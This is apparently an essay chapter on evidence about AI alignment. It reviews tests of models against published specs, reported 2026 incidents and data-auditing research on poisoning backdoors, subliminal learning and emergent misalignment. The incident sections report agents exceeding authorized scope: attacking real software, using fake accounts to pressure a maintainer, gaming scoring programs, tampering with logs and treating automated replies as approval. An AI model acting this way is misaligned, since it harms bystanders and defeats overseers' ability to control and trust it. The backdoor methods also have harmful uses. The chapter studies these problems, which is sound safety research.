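Companies publish rules that they say their models will follow, and these offer a more practical standard than a general test of ethics. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the published rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *SpecEval*. They split the documents into 118 statements, such as a rule that the assistant should be "rationally optimistic". GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each statement, such as a message from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The models answered 2,360 of these prompts, and a second model judged whether each answer complied with the rule.

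The main measure used a developer's own model to judge its own answers, on the reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules in its own assessment. Anthropic's models passed 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The averages over three different judges were similar. Google's result is the hardest to interpret because the rules used for its models came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot.

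Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that would draw out violations as well as good answers, so a user making ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, would see far lower failure rates. The comparison is also better evidence about training than about capability. OpenAI's rules call for refusals of about one sentence with no lecturing. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's rules better than OpenAI's own models overall, but did poorly on this one because they tended to explain themselves at length. They could presumably have written a short refusal, but Anthropic had trained them in another style, and only the judge received the rule.

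A model can also break a written rule while doing what people want. Another OpenAI rule, on preventing imminent harm, tells the assistant to disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. In one test, several models explained how to perform CPR, as someone trying to help a person in cardiac arrest would want, and the models acting as judges failed every one of them. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the narrow wording of the rule and missed its spirit. Gabriel described the same failure in systems that obey instructions literally.

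Ahmed and colleagues also describe an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's rules. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different kinds of feedback. The model had learned to please people in a way that OpenAI had not intended, but nothing suggests that it had become less able to understand them.

### When a rule blocks the goal

Most of the evidence about strong pressure comes from cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask a model to break into a target and score it on whether it succeeds. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during one of these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI called the agents' actions, including communicating through unauthorized channels, "misaligned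 with the goals of their assigned tasks".

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) wrote in his summary of the report that about 1,200 agents were involved over the week. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

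This is Goodhart's law on a large scale. The score was supposed to measure skill at finding security flaws, but the agents used their skill to raise the score itself. The investigators could describe this behaviour but not explain how the model acquired it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to have enough access to rerun the models, search the training data for similar incidents, and retrain models without parts of that data to see what changes. Until someone does this, we can only guess whether training rewarded this kind of cheating.

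AISI had its own incident later in July. It had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and their cyber safeguards off. AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test's scope, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other models took none in their 44 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

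The instructions were partly to blame. According to OpenAI's account of the test, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. AISI identified this as a possible cause. Even so, a person hired to test a company's security would know without being told that the job does not include deceiving a stranger. On the "understanding first" view, a machine must grasp unstated wishes like this one before people can rely on it.

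AISI then tried to find out whether Mythos 5 understood the harm its attack would do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and placed the model at a point where it could attack. In some runs they asked whether continuing would do harm, and the model often answered that the attack would harm real people. In other runs they let it continue from the same situation, and it often attacked. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its progress to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

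Mythos 5 frequently justified its actions by reasoning that its targets were simulated. If it had just been confused, it should also have sometimes mistaken a simulated target for a real person, but the researchers never saw this. They called the one-sided pattern motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the task continue, and found more of it in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. The term need not imply a humanlike motive, because training that rewards finished tasks could favour any reasoning that concludes the model may continue.

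An earlier Anthropic incident looks more like a real misunderstanding. In January 2026 a test version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, which made its task impossible. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model tried and failed to quit eight times, and eventually broke into an outside organization's machine. When Anthropic later questioned it about the target, the model said in 79% of its answers that someone had built the machine for the exercise, and in the other 21% that the machine was real but still part of the exercise. Anthropic was less worried by this case than by its later ones, which seems reasonable. Opus 4.6 was wrong about whose machine it was, much as Davidov's program was apparently wrong about a folder. Better information might have stopped Opus 4.6,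 whereas Mythos 5 carried on after receiving it.

All these incidents occurred in unusual conditions, with models that had been told to attack something and lacked the cyber safeguards that released models have. They were rare. Anthropic searched its records for other cases in which a model had reached the internet from a test, and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. It found the four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as serious. But not every case has come from tests by AI companies or AISI. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened files that were not public.

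### Opposite results for the same two models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after concluding that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework. OpenAI said that a model at this level needs safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorized actions by the model itself. In its system card, OpenAI described Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorized scope. It credited changes at every stage from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

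The same two models ranked in the opposite order in AISI's test. The institute had turned its July incident into a simulation that could not harm real people, and it tested Astra in it before the public release, with the cyber safeguards off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside its scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI reworded the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems.

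Both results could be right, because the tests put the models in different positions. AISI's test began after the model had run out of permitted options. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra proposed the unauthorized attack after the researchers gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts, and it argued that the attack was harmless or that nothing forbade it. A model may almost always stay within its scope when it can succeed there, but leave it when it can't.

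Astra asked permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A user would want an agent in doubt to ask, so Astra had improved in this respect. But asking protects people only if the agent waits for a person's answer and respects it. Müller's position that people alone should decide what a machine may do assumes that the machine will not treat an automatic message as a decision.

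At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico connects the decision to the same kind of behaviour that AISI had found. This is roughly what Boudry and Friederich predicted when they compared developers to dog breeders, since a company kept a badly behaved system off the market. It also means that only weeks after OpenAI called a model better aligned, the next version could fail on the same point.

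### Unable or unwilling

A weaker model may follow a rule only because it cannot do what the rule forbids. In that case, its compliance does not show respect for people's wishes. This possibility complicates every comparison between Astra and its predecessors.

AISI's percentages are the share of runs in which a model completed an attack. That share equals the share of runs in which the model attempts an attack, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose that Sol and Astra both attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and that Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. Their completion rates would be 6.3% and 29.1%, almost exactly what AISI measured. The two models would be equally likely to try to break the rules and would differ only in skill.

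GPT-6 Astra can complete some attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot. In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder test, in which models had permission to attack a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This does not show that Astra could do the same to a real company, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

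Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. AISI said Astra also carried out a range of unauthorized activities more often than the older models, including some that fell short of a full attack. One of these was posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Any recent language model could write such a comment. But a model that can't build the malicious code has little reason to post the comment, and a model that never thinks of the plan can't reject it. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to count how often each model considered the attack and decided against it. That would mean relying on the models' written reasoning, which AISI found to be full of invalid justifications.

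When a model shows restraint only because it lacks the ability to misbehave, that is little reason to trust the next model, because the restraint disappears once the ability arrives. Good conduct by a more capable model is therefore more informative. OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond its authorized target in a test where Sol, a less capable model, did so 48% of the time, so inability doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI sells the model, and other tests gave worse results, but the figure is evidence that training can make a more capable system keep to its limits in at least some settings.

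Comparisons avoid much of the problem if they start every model from the same point and count attempts instead of successes. Anthropic made one in its own inquiry into AISI's July incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It replayed the worst run from a particular moment, with Mythos 5 and with three other models in its place. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, while the other models did so in 0% to 13%. A gap that wide between models facing the same choice suggests that something besides the situation, probably something in their training, made the difference. However, the replays started partway through Mythos 5's own work, and another model might never have reached that point.

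Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, which counts against any simple rule that conduct worsens as capability grows. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or the newer models' ability to detect that they were being tested. Better training would mean that developers can make models more capable and more restrained at the same time, but models that behaved well because they detected a test might still attack when they don't detect one.

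## What people can and cannot find by reading the training data

Developers who cannot tell whether a model has learned good habits or only recognized a test could examine its training data instead. They can open any page of it, whereas Belyaev's team could not look up what had shaped their foxes' ancestors. But no team can read more than a tiny part of the data, and even a careful reader may not foresee what a model will learn from a page.

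### How much there is to read

Developers who publish technical reports usually state how many tokens they trained on. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives more than 30 trillion for the first stage, covering 119 languages and dialects, followed by about 5 trillion of higher quality and hundreds of billions from long documents. DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Three other reports from 2026 give smaller totals: 17 trillion in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, about 10.6 trillion in *Mellum2 Technical Report* and about 8.2 trillion in *A.X K2 Technical Report*.

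These counts are not strictly comparable, because each developer's software divides text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens using its own tokenizer and estimates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens using the others it compared.

Fifteen trillion tokens is therefore a mid-sized corpus for 2026. At three words to every four tokens, it contains about 11 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 750 million hours to read it once. That is about 375,000 person-years, at roughly 2,000 working hours a year. Each additional trillion tokens adds about 25,000 person-years.

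| Model | Training tokens | Person-years to read them once |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | 205,000 |
| Mellum2 | 10.6 trillion | 265,000 |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 425,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 825,000 |
| Qwen3 | over 35 trillion | over 875,000 |

This estimate is rough, but correcting it would not make the training data feasible for people to read. *Towards Faster Language Model Inference Using Mixture-of-Experts Flow Matching* (2026) describes web and encyclopedia pages that average 501 words and 770 tokens per document, or about 0.65 words per token. At that ratio, 15 trillion tokens would take about 325,000 person-years to read. Developers may also train on some passages more than once, so there may be less distinct text to read. But people read computer code and mathematics more slowly than 250 words a minute, which would add time.

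A company that wanted to finish reading the data in a year would need 375,000 readers, each of whom would see less than 0.0003% of the text. If the same odd claim appeared in a thousand documents, nearly a thousand different readers would probably each see it once, and someone would have to combine their reports to notice the pattern.

Much of the text is machine-generated. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's models, mostly by rephrasing web pages. Developers also share sources. About 70% of Motif 3's corpus comes from Nemotron, a family of public data sets from the chipmaker Nvidia, and A.X K2's developers used some of the same sets. A thorough audit of a shared data set would therefore help several developers, but any fault it missed could affect all their models.

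Post-training uses far less text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion post-training tokens for the Olmo 3 family, compared with about 6 trillion for the earlier stages. Reading the post-training text once would take about 1,100 person-years, which a large company could pay for.

### What audits have found

Auditors therefore read samples or search for specific content. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus of 365 million English web pages that developers had used to train several well-known models. At 156 billion tokens, C4 is about a hundredth the size of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The researchers identified where the pages came from, searched the text, and compared the finished corpus with the pages its filters had removed.

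The largest single source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so a translation program probably produced much of their text. Scanning software introduced further errors into older patents. The corpus also contained nearly 34 million tokens from US military websites. These findings surprised researchers already familiar with such corpora, though none of this is necessarily harmful.

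Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for the questions and answers of standard AI tests. They found exact copies of about a quarter of the reference summaries for one summarizing test and about 5% of the first sentences in WNLI, a test built from Winograd schemas. Melanie Mitchell had warned that models may do well on a test because they have seen its contents, and this kind of search can check for that directly. But it finds only exact matches, so it misses paraphrases.

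C4's makers discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms, which removed about 30 million pages that had passed the other filters. Researchers found that the list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about gay and transgender people. Somebody who read all of C4 could not have learned this without also seeing the discarded pages.

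Dodge and colleagues also looked for the source of a model's bias in its training data. They asked a question-answering model 294,000 questions that made it choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This difference is a plausible source of the bias, but a correlation cannot prove it. The researchers would have had little reason to compare these two words, among the many thousands in the corpus, if earlier researchers had not already found the bias in models' answers.

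Sampling can turn up faults that nobody has thought to search for. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked 205 collections of text in particular languages, usually 100 lines from each. In fifteen collections, the sample contained no correct sentences. In CCAligned, a set of translations, fewer than half the sampled lines were correct in 44 of the 65 languages checked. Some lines were in the wrong language or were not language at all.

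An English speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in less than two minutes, while a volunteer who didn't know a language might spend two hours with dictionaries. The volunteers read about 21,000 sentences out of more than 18 billion, or roughly one in 870,000. That was enough to show that some of these collections were useless, because when most of a collection is wrong, almost any small sample will reveal it.

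The results also depended on which collections the auditors sampled. In mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, Kreutzer and colleagues found 72% of the sampled lines acceptable when they counted every language equally, but 93% when they weighted the languages by size. The worst faults were in small languages. A reader who picked lines at random from the whole corpus would mostly have seen large languages and concluded that the data were in good condition.

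Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu reported in 2020 that the labels in 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection widely used in research, included racial slurs, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew the collection. People could go through the labels because there were far fewer labels than images. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse images among those listed in LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion images that developers had used to train image generators. Its researchers relied largely on software that compares images with records of known abuse material. This software spares people from looking at billions of images, but it works best for images that investigators have already identified.

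### What a clean sample proves

If auditors read n random documents and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in every n documents in the corpus are bad. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a fraction p of all documents is bad, the chance that n random documents include no bad one is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After 100 clean documents, for example, auditors can rule out only rates above about 3% at that confidence level.

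The bound is much less reassuring as a count of documents than as a percentage. Suppose the 15 trillion tokens make up 10 billion documents of 1,500 tokens each, so each takes four and a half minutes to read.

| Documents read, all clean | Reading time for one person | Bad documents that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 working day | 300 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 months | 3 million |
| 1 million | 37.5 years | 30,000 |
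| 120 million | 4,500 years | 250 |

The rule also assumes that the auditors draw documents at random from the entire corpus and recognize every bad one. If they miss half of the bad documents they read, the bound doubles. They can find more bad documents by concentrating on the sources they suspect, but then a clean result covers only those sources.

Whether 30,000 bad documents out of 10 billion are tolerable depends on how they affect the model. Thirty thousand pages with the wrong date for a battle would probably have little effect if millions of other pages had the right one. Until recently, many researchers assumed that large corpora would dilute deliberate attacks in the same way.

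### A few documents among billions

Data poisoning means planting items in a corpus to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker can do this without breaking into a company, because developers collect much of their text from the public web. Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion tokens, more than most attackers could plant.

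Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. The behaviour here was producing gibberish.

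Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens.

They found the same pattern in post-training. They trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests, but included examples in which it complied if the request contained a certain phrase. How often this backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the phrase, so someone testing it would have seen a well-behaved model unless they happened to type the phrase.

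By the rule of three, auditors would have to read about 120 million documents, which would take 4,500 person-years, for a 95% chance of finding even one of 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion. One discovery might be enough, because if the other poisoned documents shared some distinctive wording, a computer search could find them in minutes. Otherwise, auditors who kept reading at random and deleting the poisoned documents they found would have to read about 60% of the corpus to reduce the 250 to 100, the number with which the attack failed in the experiment.

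Poisoning a leading model may take more than 250 documents. The largest corpus in the experiment was less than 2% of 15 trillion tokens, and producing gibberish is simpler than, say, stealing files when a certain company's name appears. Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean text gradually weakened a second backdoor, and they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

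*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoned text that made models prefer one of two named things over the other. After the models learned to follow instructions, one with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This suggests that post-training may remove more of a poison's effect in larger models. But the preference could show up in ordinary answers, where training on ordinary examples might correct it. Post-training has much less to correct when a backdoor is triggered only by a rare phrase. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, although those researchers added the backdoors after pretraining.

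A small number of documents can affect a model even if no attacker planted them. A model might by chance learn something odd about a rare chemical or an obscure piece of software from a few hundred web pages, because the corpus contains little else on the subject. These pages would probably have less effect than poisoned ones, which an attacker writes to push the model in a single direction.

### Text that looks innocent

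A reader who found the relevant documents might still see nothing wrong with them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes on a trait to another through text that has no apparent connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several open models:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
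2. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples.
3. They trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same underlying model, on those examples. The student never saw the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student questions such as which animal it liked best.

In some cases, the student named cats far more often than before. In another version, according to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored owls also mentioned owls in answers to everyday questions. A person could read all 10,000 lists of numbers without finding any mention of owls or cats.

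*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains the effect with a short derivation. Let θ₀ be the student's initial parameters, and let the teacher be a slightly altered copy with parameters θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change and ε is its size. Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student by a small step δ, which changes the squared distance between student and teacher by |δ|² − 2ε(δ · Δ). If ε is 1 and the student takes a step of length 0.1, of which only 0.02 is in the teacher's direction, the result is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, so the student has moved closer to the teacher. It may therefore pick up some of the teacher's preference for cats, even though it was trained only to imitate lists of numbers.

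This also suggests why the teacher and student should start from the same model. The same parameters have different functions in an unrelated model, so there is no particular reason to expect a step that makes it better at imitating the numbers to bring it closer to the teacher's preferences. The derivation only partly explains the cat experiment, because the teacher in that experiment had received an instruction and its parameters were unchanged.

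Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them. One model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 20.8%, 50.4% and 22.0% of answers with small, medium and large additions, respectively. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. When they removed the prompt used in training, the 50.4% dropped to 12.9%.

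*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard procedure produced a meaningful transfer in only one of four models. The procedure failed altogether to transfer a more complicated idea, that AI is superior to humans, although the paper also develops a stronger procedure. The effect was more reliable in the OpenAI models that Cloud and colleagues trained through the company's paid service. But OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies.

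Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence that ordinary machine-written text passes on dangerous traits. It matters here mainly because every audit by reading assumes that harmful data must look harmful to a person, and subliminal learning contradicts that assumption. Nief and colleagues cite a study which found that transfer depended on the particular digits in the numbers where teacher and student would have made different predictions, and that it stopped when the student's training skipped those digits. A program with access to both models could find those digits, but a person reading the data could not.

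Developers commonly train a student model on the outputs of teacher models. DeepSeek, for instance, trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match the probabilities they assigned to possible next tokens. Nobody could audit that second stage by reading documents, because the single model learned mostly from numbers.

### Faults with unexpected effects

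In another set of experiments, a competent reader could have seen the fault in the training data, but the model learned much more from the data than that fault. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. None of the examples contained anything about violence or power. Afterwards, when asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

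At one minute per example, one person could read all 6,000 in two and a half working weeks. A programmer would have noticed the security flaws and expected the model to write insecure code, but hardly anyone would have expected it to threaten people.

The best-known figures for the effect overstate how often it happened. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues observed it in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected for interesting results. For 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still alarming in a model that millions of people might use.

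OpenAI's researchers found that training data other than computer code could cause the same problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, again with 6,000 examples each. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice, which a reader is more likely to overlook, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice.

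They also mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was bad, but for computer code it took three-quarters. Sampling works well at those levels. If a quarter of a data set is bad, someone who reads 11 random examples has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one bad one, provided they know enough medicine to recognize it. Emergent misalignment differs in this way from a backdoor, which needs only a few documents. The difficulty for reviewers is predicting what the bad examples will do to the model.

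Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to what the model had learned earlier. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, and compared the model before and after the bad training. One feature that had become more active responded most strongly to passages in which morally dubious characters speak. Increasing it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned versions behave better. The model seems to have learned during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. Training on bad advice then made it more likely to imitate a villain, because a villain would give such advice.

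In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched one million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for the source of such features. The documents most closely connected with them were stories about villains and domination. A sensible reviewer would not have flagged these as dangerous in themselves, since novels, history books and news reports are full of bad people. A model that had never read about cruelty might also be worse at recognizing it, which would be a problem if, as Marcus and Davis think, a machine needs a concept of harm.

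Other researchers have had mixed success in reproducing emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o. To separate it from the general degradation that any further training can cause, they compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. In one test, models finished a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them. The model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. But of the 12 open models they tested, only 2 became misaligned in both training runs, and those 2 each had more than 200 billion parameters.

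Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the rate of misaligned answers was well under 1%. But the models in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which were trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts. Wang and colleagues also found bad advice more damaging than bad code. The effect of model size is unclear. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and thirteen data sets, reports no clear relationship.

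The effect is fairly easy to undo once someone has noticed it. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it by training a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had usually learned most of the narrow task before the wider change appeared, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. For both remedies, developers have to test the model's behaviour or examine its internal features, and they cannot tell when to stop by reading the examples.

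*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributed to emergent misalignment. The harmful examples were broadly the same across models, but the most influential ones varied with a model's family and size. A list of the worst documents for one model would therefore be an imperfect guide to which documents to look for when training another, even if the developer used the same corpus for both.

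## Whether a small reviewed data set can govern a large unread one

A developer might reply that people could review the post-training data alone, because pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training shapes its conduct. The post-training data is a small fraction of the text, and the examples that matter most for conduct might fit in a few books. Similarly, an employer gives a new assistant a handbook and looks over the first few weeks of work, but doesn't check everything the assistant has ever read.

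The reply holds only if a small data set can determine which behaviours from pretraining a model will show, and if its influence extends to situations the set does not contain.

### Forty contractors

The best early evidence came from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how the company turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which tried to do what the user asked. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, after a screening test of how well they recognized harmful answers and the preferences of different groups. The work had three steps:

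1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This data set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Even four answers give six pairs to compare, so the rankings contained at least 198,000 comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on them, in which the gap between two scores represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other. A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
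3. The model answered 31,000 prompts that no contractor had labelled. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model towards higher scores.

If each prompt in the second step had six answers and each answer took a minute to read, the 40 contractors would have needed about two working weeks to do the ranking. Tuning had a large effect. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the tuned model's answers 85% of the time. The tuned models also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, but they did no better on tests of social bias.

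InstructGPT apparently learned something general about following instructions that went beyond its examples. More than 96% of the data was in English, but the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. It could also answer questions about computer code, which was rare in the data too.

However, Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that the model learned the preferences of the contractors and of the researchers who instructed them. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even though OpenAI's final evaluations gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness. The model also only wrote text, so the contractors' ratings did not test what it would do with access to somebody's files.

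### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used far less data. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 examples, without ratings or reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The whole set was about 750,000 tokens, which one person could read in a working week.

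On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size that the researchers trained on 52,000 examples from an earlier project. Its 1,000 training examples included no conversations with several turns, yet it could hold one, and it became much better at this when the researchers added 30 sample dialogues.

Zhou and colleagues explained these results with their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which kind of text to produce for users. A base model might continue a question with an answer, more questions or an insult, since all of these occur on the web, and the examples teach it to choose the answer.

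If the hypothesis is right, developers only have to get a model to select the respectful conduct it has already read about. But a small set of bad examples can also lead it to select bad conduct, as emergent misalignment shows.

LIMA's safety results show how much depends on what the examples cover, since a few examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests but not to recognize all of them. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit.

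### What selection leaves out

Later tests found that the hypothesis was roughly right about style but incomplete about skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained models on increasing numbers of examples. Style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but performance on tasks such as mathematics kept rising according to a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is performance, D is the number of examples and b is a constant. If b were 10, each doubling of the data would improve performance by about 7%. Post-training could also help a model absorb facts that postdate its pretraining data, which cannot be explained by selection from what the model already learned.

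*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated the superficial part of what post-training had taught and added only that part to base models. This made them safe and non-toxic on the paper's tests, but they still trailed the fully trained models in mathematics and truthfulness. The result is encouraging for the use of a small reviewed set, because refusing a harmful request seems to need less new learning than solving a problem. But truthfulness also matters for conduct, because an agent that is wrong about what a folder contains can do harm without meaning to.

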